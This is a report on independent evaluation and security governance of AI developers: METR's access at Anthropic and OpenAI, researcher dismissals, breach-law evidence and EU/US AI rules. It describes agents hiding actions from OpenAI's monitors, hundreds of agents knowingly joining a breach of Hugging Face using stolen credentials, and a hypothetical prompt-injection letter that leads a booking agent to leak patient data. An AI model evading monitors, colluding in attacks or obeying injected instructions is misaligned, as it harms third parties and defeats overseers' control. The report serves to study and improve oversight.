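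A few outsiders now see far more than they used to. METR, which began as part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, assessed GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning that the team could not reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing some extra training of its own. By October 2026, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic.

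### Flaw reports from strangers

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot for flaws and write about them. But the developer's terms of use may forbid the tests, and the developer may ignore the report or close the account.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, makes three proposals to improve outside scrutiny of AI developers. The first is a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with agreed rules for how researchers conduct tests. The second is for developers to accept reports about many kinds of flaw and give legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. The third is a shared system that passes each report to everyone the flaw affects.

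Suppose a researcher finds that a letter with certain wording makes a hospital's booking agent email the patient list to a stranger. A good report would include the model version, the letter's text and how often the attack worked, so that the developer could reproduce it. The hospital, the vendor that built the agent and any other developer whose model is vulnerable to the same letter also need to know. Without a shared reporting system, the researcher has to find and persuade each of them separately.

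Some AI developers have set up bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. OpenAI opened one in April 2023, but at first excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what its models wrote. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for certain jailbreaks, initially only to people it invited. A scheme that one company runs for its own products doesn't pass reports on to competitors.

Government testers can examine AI developers more easily than independent researchers can. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart, and it gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the testers understand the product before they attacked the released version. Independent researchers work without that help. OpenAI thanked the Hacktron researchers who broke into its employees' accounts in July, but researchers need a promise of protection before they start such work.

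### What METR can see at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company wants them. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to look at this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

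According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR concludes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

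Anthropic excludes architecture because of the high risk of leaks, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The exclusion is understandable, but it weakens security. Investigators reconstructed the July breach largely by reading the reasoning that OpenAI's agents wrote down before they acted, and some AI company workers have discussed designs that would reason for longer but write less of it down. METR could probably detect such a change by testing the finished model, but it would be less likely to learn of the plan while the company could still easily abandon it.

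Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, is also at an early stage. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access that would let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says it approves new evaluators' reports before publication because they are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship with the company. This reason has some merit, because an inexperienced evaluator can misread a test. But the policy also means that evaluators have to earn the company's trust before they can publish something it dislikes.

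Sources told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although their chief executives had endorsed editorial independence in September. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

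### Two arrangements at OpenAI

During the summer, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access for the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach and for a separate pilot, in which they looked for weaknesses in the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes much more restrictive terms for the pilot than METR had at Anthropic.

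| Arrangement | Who got in | What they could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, breach inquiry | Three researchers, for six days | Records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not OpenAI's safeguards or response | OpenAI could redact; METR could say whether the redactions affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI, monitoring pilot | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | The public got a broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
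| Anthropic, from October | Six METR staff | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but not model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can dispute them publicly |

Time limited the inquiry as much as secrecy did. OpenAI and the evaluators first planned a two-day visit, but it became six days over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, so they would have missed those records if they had left after two days. Even in six days, the three researchers could not have read everything closely. With about 1,200 agents on the message board, each researcher would have had to cover about 67 agents a day.

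Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

In the monitoring pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a public summary came out on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. The delay gave OpenAI time for repairs and was shorter than the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives software vendors. But software researchers can publish the details after 90 days, whereas METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a summary.

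OpenAI told Reuters earlier in October that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose this in the pilot, though they expect greater transparency next time. The Wall Street Journal reports that METR has said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share, but readers still cannot tell how serious those findings were.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

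Employees know about plans and arguments that an evaluator may never hear of. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the breach.

The dispute began with model architecture. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni shared it inside OpenAI and wrote a similar one with colleagues. He says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with him. On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the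 report "confused", but the company began looking for a leak.

Balesni says that investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the article.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and an investigation found a "significant breach of trust" | OpenAI wanted to punish them for raising safety concerns or working closely with outsiders |
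| Did they leak secrets? | It says they mishandled sensitive information but has published no details | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company |
| Why did the Signal messages matter? | OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| What did Wang do? | It had no problem with her access to an executive's email account | OpenAI said she had repeatedly opened the executive's email; she says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |
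| What did OpenAI tell them? | It generally keeps employment matters private | It gave them no written explanation |

According to The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in an open letter to the company's oversight bodies.

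Nobody outside the company can tell from public information which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing the secret it is trying to protect. But it could show any such evidence to someone both sides trust, and the researchers say they haven't received even a written accusation. Neither side can use the disappearing messages to show whether there was a leak.

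The dismissals could discourage scrutiny even if OpenAI was right about the policy breaches, because an employee who doesn't know what the three researchers did wrong can't easily avoid doing the same. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers fear the company's handling of the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, and how many people share that fear is unknown.

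Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories. Such a list protects worried employees and makes real leaks easier to prove. In October, METR (which has since hired Greenblatt) proposed that developers also let evaluators interview staff privately.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. On 9 October the company said it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details within weeks.

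### The call for radical transparency

After the breach, Clem Delangue asked for "radical transparency", which would go further than anything an embedded evaluator offers because anyone could study the details. ITPro reports that he also wanted $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. OpenAI announced the same day that it was conducting a thorough review with its own safety committee and outside advisers it did not name.

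A month later, OpenAI's technical report and METR's account of the agents' reasoning became public. They contain much more than companies usually publish about a breach, but they are mostly summaries and selected quotations. A cryptographer could check the attack on SIKE. By contrast, a researcher who suspects that METR misread the agents' motives cannot check this against the full transcripts.

OpenAI would have had good reasons to remove some material from the transcripts, which probably contain working attacks and other people's stolen credentials. But those reasons don't apply to most of what 1,200 agents wrote to each other. Hugging Face may get a closer look at Anthropic, which says the two companies are in early discussions about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator.

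### Whether access makes evaluators dependent

A company that can refuse future evaluations has some influence over what evaluators report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting their report on the breach. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

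METR's report was independent to some degree, although a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody could call it independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact what it disliked and withdraw access in future. The report revealed that hundreds of agents had knowingly joined an attack on another company, a finding OpenAI must have disliked. METR also stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Dependence on a developer is more likely to lead evaluators to agree not to ask certain questions, such as those about OpenAI's safeguards.

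METR depends less on the companies it assesses for money than did the evaluators Anderson studied, whose clients paid them. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It depends much more on companies for access. *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments, 19 of which METR carried out in partnership with companies. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish model weights, so METR could test those models without asking for access.

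Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it, but Anthropic still chooses them. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Evaluators would have less to fear from writing a critical report if they kept their access for a fixed period, whatever they published.

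### Whether access creates new leaks

Developers' worry about leaks is reasonable too. Every evaluator is another person who could take a secret to a rival, and evaluators may move between companies more often than employees do. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

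These precautions have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to mention a problem in front of a colleague who is there to observe. Separating the teams would make comparisons between companies harder, and comparison is one of the most useful things an outsider can offer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. This access let METR make a comparison that no company's own staff could have made.

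An evaluator may also be easier to break into than the company it examines. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes outside advice on security and automated alerts for unusual access, which are escalated if nobody resolves them within 12 hours. An intruder could copy a lot in that time, so keeping the secrets on the developer's premises is safer. In OpenAI's pilot, the evaluators used company devices that never left the building.

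The added risk also depends on how many people already have access. If 500 employees can read a document, letting six METR staff read it increases the number of possible leakers by just over 1 per cent. If only ten people know a design, adding the same six increases it by 60 per cent. This gives some reason to limit access to architecture, but little reason to hide alert records or test procedures that hundreds of employees can already read.

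### Evidence that scrutiny changed a decision

Outsiders have found problems that companies missed. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring early in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, and the pilot at OpenAI had a similar result. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the pilot, so it might have found some of the problems on its own.

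There is also evidence that reviewers can change what a company writes about risk. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section in Anthropic's February risk report, and the updated version covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Anthropic provided five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for these reviews, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A better explanation of risk is useful, but Anthropic could provide one without changing how it trained or used the model.

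METR's report on the breach may have had a larger effect by reaching the public. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, told The Wall Street Journal that it had been a shock. He resigned days later with a public warning, and within weeks the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed slower development and promised to allow embedded evaluators. But OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so it is hard to know how much METR's contributed.

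More convincing evidence would be a dated record of a decision that disadvantaged the developer, such as delaying a model's scheduled release because an evaluator found a danger the company's own staff had missed. The evaluator would need to have seen the original plan and confirmed the change. Evidence against the value of scrutiny would include a company releasing a model despite an evaluator's serious objection, or ending an evaluator's access after a critical report. A long run of reviews with no recorded disagreement could mean either that the developers were careful or that the evaluators were reluctant to object.

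On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Anyone can compare the reviews with Anthropic's next report to see which criticisms the company accepted, and METR's staff can now also check whether the company's practices changed.

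## Do security rules, audits and boards reduce breaches?

An audit that changes a company's practices improves its security only if breaches then become rarer or less harmful. People who think security depends mainly on institutions need measured evidence of this effect, and researchers have looked for it in ordinary computing for well over a decade.

Comparing the number of breaches before and after a new rule often doesn't show whether the rule reduced them, because the rule also changes which breaches get counted. Reported breaches in the United States rose after states began requiring companies to disclose them, since many companies had previously kept quiet. A good audit can also raise the count by uncovering breaches that a company had missed.

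### Laws that make companies admit breaches

Anderson found that banks took more care when they had to bear the losses from fraud. Disclosure laws are meant to create a similar incentive, because a company that has to tell customers about a breach may lose those customers. California passed the first such law, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that these laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent. States adopted the laws at different times, so the paper compares the change in identity theft complaints after each state's law took effect with the change over the same period in states without a law. It uses complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and adjusts for differences between states, such as unemployment.

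The estimate is uncertain. In a working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated a reduction of 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. An earlier version, with data only up to 2007, found a reduction of 2 per cent, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

Romanosky and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints covered every kind of identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. They say breaches caused up to 35 per cent of known cases. If the laws affected only those cases, thefts caused by breaches must have fallen by at least 17 per cent to produce a 6.1 per cent fall in the total. That would be a large effect for laws that mainly require companies to send notification letters, so something else may have contributed.

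The main weakness of this comparison is that complaints might have changed differently in states that adopted the laws and states that didn't, even without the laws. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted laws sooner. But companies have to follow the law of the state where each customer lives, so many companies in states without a law had to disclose some breaches. This would make the laws look less effective than they were.

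A fall in identity theft does not show that companies became more secure, because customers who are warned can protect themselves. Few seem to have done so, though. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring.

Stricter breach notification laws did no better than weaker ones, but Romanosky and colleagues' measure of strictness combined several features, including whether customers could sue. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, objects to treating these laws as if they all did the same thing. The laws also differ in whether a company has to inform regulators and in how likely harm must be before it has to disclose a breach. A combined measure could miss the effect of one useful feature if the others have none.

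*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers leave a company after a breach. In September 2014, the US retailer Home Depot acknowledged a breach in which thieves took 56 million card numbers. The researchers compared 188 Home Depot shops within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that were farther away, since angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. Over 20 weeks, they found no evidence that the shops near a Lowe's lost sales.

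They could easily have missed a moderate loss, though. Their standard errors are compatible with a fall in sales of up to about 16 per cent, or a fall in visits of about 5 per cent. Customers without a nearby Lowe's may also have gone to smaller shops, which would hide some of the damage. Hydari and colleagues cite another study, of a retailer with several sales channels, in which customers affected by a breach spent less in the affected channel, but some moved to another of the company's channels and the effect faded.

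Fear of losing customers therefore seems to be a weak incentive, and it is probably even weaker for an AI developer whose agents harm third parties.

### Voluntary and compelled spending in hospitals

Lawmakers can also press organisations to spend more on security. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared investments US healthcare organisations made before a security failure with those made after one. The sample included 2,386 hospitals over five years (Johnson, 2013, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*).

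When Kwon and Johnson measured investment in money, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4 per cent lower rate of failures. Reactive spending made no measurable difference. Under legal pressure, the benefit of proactive spending fell to about 1 per cent per unit, but the evidence for this drop is borderline because the estimate is only about 1.9 times its standard error.

In the same analysis, however, the law was associated with a failure rate almost 80 per cent lower for a hospital with no measured security spending. That figure is an extrapolation, since few hospitals spend nothing, but it suggests that the law didn't make hospitals less secure.

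Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* suggests that extra spending achieved less under legal pressure because hospitals were trying to satisfy the mandate instead of analysing their own threats. Another possible explanation is that the law had already led hospitals to fix the easiest problems, leaving less for extra spending to improve.

The main weakness of the study is that hospitals chose when to invest. Managers who buy protection before anything goes wrong are probably careful in other ways too, while reactive investments are made only by hospitals that have already had a security failure. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on correctly modelling why hospitals chose as they did.

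Other research suggests that the quality of compliance matters. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that some firms adopt security practices only symbolically, which affects how much they benefit. This resembles the engineers' complaint about paper compliance. Kroll (2014), a consultancy that had provided survey data for another study by Kwon and Johnson, reports that compliance helped the worst hospitals, but that organisations that kept a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their investments.

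Security spending may even attract attackers. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which security investment was associated with fewer breaches at less digitalised organisations but more at highly digitalised ones. Li and colleagues attribute the latter result to sophisticated hackers using such investments as hints about which targets are valuable. If they are right, AI developers have more reason to worry than most companies. Alternatively, companies may invest because they already face more attacks. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 US-listed firms over eight years, treats security investment and breaches as affecting each other, and concludes that security measures may not prevent breaches unless firms also raise security awareness.

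There is less evidence on whether it matters who makes the decisions. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Liu and colleagues, who found fewer breaches at higher-education institutions that made IT decisions centrally. Central control may help because one office can see every system, but well-run universities may both find it easier to centralise and have fewer breaches for other reasons.

### What the Cyber Essentials figures can show

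The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme appears to offer much stronger evidence. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and presented this as proof that the scheme works.

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is more cautious. It cites an earlier figure, from 2022 claims, that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. The evaluators surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. They did not try to measure whether certification reduced successful attacks, partly because attacks are infrequent and organisations may not admit to them.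 They also couldn't match similar organisations in the two groups.

The main problem with the insurance figures is selection bias. Careful organisations may be more likely both to get a certificate and to avoid breaches, whether or not the certificate helps. The following numbers are invented to illustrate a case in which certification has no effect.

| Invented example | 10,000 certified firms | 10,000 uncertified firms |
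|---|---|---|
| Careful firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim | 9,500 firms, 95 claims | 3,000 firms, 30 claims |
| Careless firms, each with a 10% chance of a claim | 500 firms, 50 claims | 7,000 firms, 700 claims |
| Total | 145 claims | 730 claims |

The certified firms make 80 per cent fewer claims, but a careful firm has the same 1 per cent chance of a claim with or without a certificate. Giving certificates to the 7,000 careless firms in the second column would not reduce their claims.

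Selection alone could explain the gap only if careless firms were much more likely to claim than careful ones. If they were three times as likely, selection could produce a gap of at most 67 per cent, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. They would have to be at least five times as likely to explain a gap of 80 per cent, and at least twelve and a half times as likely to explain one of 92 per cent. Differences that large are possible, but the scheme probably has some effect.

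How organisations get their insurance could also affect the figures. Cyber Essentials includes cyber insurance at no extra cost, and an organisation that got cover without seeking it may be less likely to claim than one that bought it out of worry.

Certified organisations are an unusual group. The Record reports that fewer than 1 per cent of eligible UK organisations held a certificate in early 2024. But 35 per cent of the users DSIT surveyed first got one mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing these firms with similar firms just outside the requirement would reduce selection bias, because fewer of the certified firms would have sought a certificate out of an interest in security.

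The government doesn't yet have the data for a good comparison. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) says the government knows which organisations are certified but not whether they reported an incident in the previous 12 months. Narayan relied on the 92 per cent figure instead.

Even if the certificate were proven to reduce breaches, that would not show that governance matters more than engineering, because the certificate requires technical controls. Organisations have to configure firewalls, set up their devices securely, limit user access, block malware and install security updates. DSIT cites a laboratory study of 200 internet-based vulnerabilities in which these controls dealt with 99 per cent, compared with none when the controls were absent. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt with 69 per cent of 137 vulnerabilities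 fully and another 29 per cent partly.

The scheme may contribute by getting organisations to use these controls and keep using them. Users told DSIT that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, though the evaluators suspected they were overconfident. DSIT also surveyed 53 organisations that lacked Cyber Essentials but were certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and 42 per cent said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that an organisation can pass an audit of its security management and still lack some basic protections.

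### The inquiry into Microsoft

An inquiry can sometimes explain why a particular company's defences failed, which insurance statistics cannot do. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, reported on a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. Hackers linked to China had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

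The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021. That year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process contributed to an outage, and it had no automatic system for replacing them. A separate flaw let the hackers use this key, which was meant for consumer accounts, to enter business accounts. The State Department found the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written.

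The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. That finding comes close to comparing companies with similar technology but different governance, although the board didn't compare their breach rates.

Microsoft had already begun a security programme in November 2023 and expanded it after the report. It began considering security when setting senior executives' pay and told employees to put security ahead of new features. It also moved signing keys into specialised hardware and automated their replacement. The board's criticism of the company's culture therefore led partly to an engineering fix that doesn't depend on employees remembering to replace the keys.

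Nobody knows how many breaches these changes have prevented. In July 2025, attackers compromised hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server software after the company's first patches proved incomplete. The attacks show why a list of reforms can't be used to measure security, but they don't show that the programme failed, because SharePoint servers that customers run themselves are a different product from Exchange Online.

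The same board members will not be able to check Microsoft's progress, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them in January 2025, along with the members of its other advisory committees. They were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies at the time. The board never had the power to demand documents or make Microsoft follow its recommendations.

### Surveys that link AI governance to breaches

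FedTech, a magazine about government technology, claims that studies "consistently show" more AI-related breaches at organisations whose governance hasn't kept up with their use of AI, but it doesn't name any of the studies. The best-known surveys don't establish that better governance prevents breaches.

The SANS Institute interviewed 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders for its 2026 survey. Muncaster (2026) reports in *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* that half the leaders had a formal AI governance programme, while 44 per cent said they were in the early stages of writing a policy. Some leaders gave both answers. With only 57 leaders, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

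The share of organisations using AI in their security work rose from 50 per cent the previous year to 78 per cent. The share reporting significant shortcomings in detecting and responding to threats also rose, from 45 to 63 per cent. Badly managed AI may have made security worse, but teams may also have faced more attacks or become better at noticing their own weaknesses. Muncaster's account gives no breach rates for organisations with and without a governance programme. SANS recommends more training, among other things. The advice may be sound, but SANS sells training and so has a commercial interest in recommending it.

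IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2025 looks more directly relevant. IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsored the research, and the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 63 per cent had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of that group lacked proper access controls for AI.

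Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the 63 per cent figure has no comparison group. If 63 per cent of organisations without a breach also lacked a finished policy, the figures would give no reason to think a policy helps. The 97 per cent figure has the same problem, and it describes only about 78 organisations. People may also judge their controls more harshly after an attacker has got past them. And access control is a technical measure, so engineers can cite the 97 per cent figure as readily as advocates of governance can.

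IBM also found that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations where employees heavily used unapproved AI tools. Those tools may have made the breaches worse. But an organisation that can't control which tools its staff use may also be slow to notice an intruder, and a written AI policy would not necessarily fix that.

A stronger kind of survey follows the same organisations over time. The fifth round of the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) covered 521 businesses and 273 charities, many of which had taken part before. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to have improved their use of the five Cyber Essentials controls by their next interview. Those that had suffered only minor incidents showed no clear change.

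Breaches can therefore lead organisations to improve their security. A survey that measures policies and past breaches at the same time could find more breaches among organisations with strong policies, even if those policies were now preventing attacks. The longitudinal survey can partly separate cause from effect by recording which came first. But it covers cyber security in general and doesn't assign policies at random, so it can't show whether AI governance prevents breaches.

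### A trial that could settle the question for AI

Suppose many hospitals use the same booking agent. Researchers could randomly divide them into four groups, varying the technical controls and the governance separately.

| | Ordinary oversight | Regular outside audits, with the power to suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on whom the agent can email | Group for comparison | Effect of stronger governance alone |
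| Agent can email only approved addresses | Effect of a technical control alone | Effect of both together |

Random assignment would address selection bias, because careful hospitals would be about equally common in every group. The researchers would also have to check whether the audits led hospitals to install the same email limit, since the trial would then measure the effect of that limit twice.

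A trial that measured real breaches would have to be large. If 4 per cent of hospitals had a breach each year and stronger governance halved that rate, researchers would need about 1,140 hospitals with the audits and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also depend on hospitals noticing and reporting their breaches.

Test attacks would be quicker and more reliable. Outside testers could send every hospital letters with hidden instructions, using invented patient records. They would not know which hospitals had the audits. If the attacks succeeded at 40 per cent of hospitals without the audits and 20 per cent of those with them, about 80 hospitals in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The testers would need to adapt their attacks to each defence, as Nasr and colleagues did, and record how many ordinary bookings the agent still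 completed.

There are too few leading AI developers to randomise whole companies in this way, but each runs thousands of tests of its own models. A developer that lacks OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts could introduce it for a random half of its teams and let on-call staff in the other half decide whether to pause a test. An embedded evaluator could then stage simulated escapes in both groups and publish how long staff took to stop each one.

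## Whether AI security laws and commitments can be enforced in time

Developers can choose whether to take part in such an experiment, but they are legally required to follow statutes. By December 2026, several statutes covered the security of the most capable AI models. Their effect depends on which models they cover, who checks compliance, and whether a regulator can act before harm occurs.

### What each rule requires

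Compulsory reporting of AI incidents is new. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The EU's AI Act has the broadest security duties. They apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers have to test these models with simulated attacks, assess and reduce their risks, and protect the models and the machines they run on from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Publishing the weights under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires developers to inform the Commission's AI Office of serious incidents "without undue delay".

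A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, is more specific. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They must also state which attackers their safeguards are meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, much like the attackers that RAND's third security level covers.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require large developers to write their own safety frameworks, publish them and follow them.

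| Rule | Main security duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test and protect the model; report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Name the attackers to stop; report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | The AI Office | None of its own | August 2025 |
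| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights; report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
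| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board review | Auditors and board members whom the company chooses | None | September 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 adds compulsory outside audits, but only from 2028. In Europe, developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Models that stay inside the company

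The Next Web reported in August that Europe's reporting rules might not apply to the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released this model.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but covers testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the July test fell outside the Act. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed, saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

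The Act's preamble gives the official some support. It exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, but only if that use doesn't affect people's rights. Agents that log in with other people's credentials arguably fail this condition.

The rules may also have applied to this breach for a simpler reason. A few of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If a breach involved only an unreleased model, the Commission would have to rely much more heavily on its official's interpretation, which the developer could challenge in court.

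Even under that interpretation, the Act applies only once a model gets out, so the Commission can demand a report afterwards but can't require the developer to disconnect a risky service beforehand. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. If she is wrong, developers have the fewest duties for their newest models during testing, which is when the July breach began.

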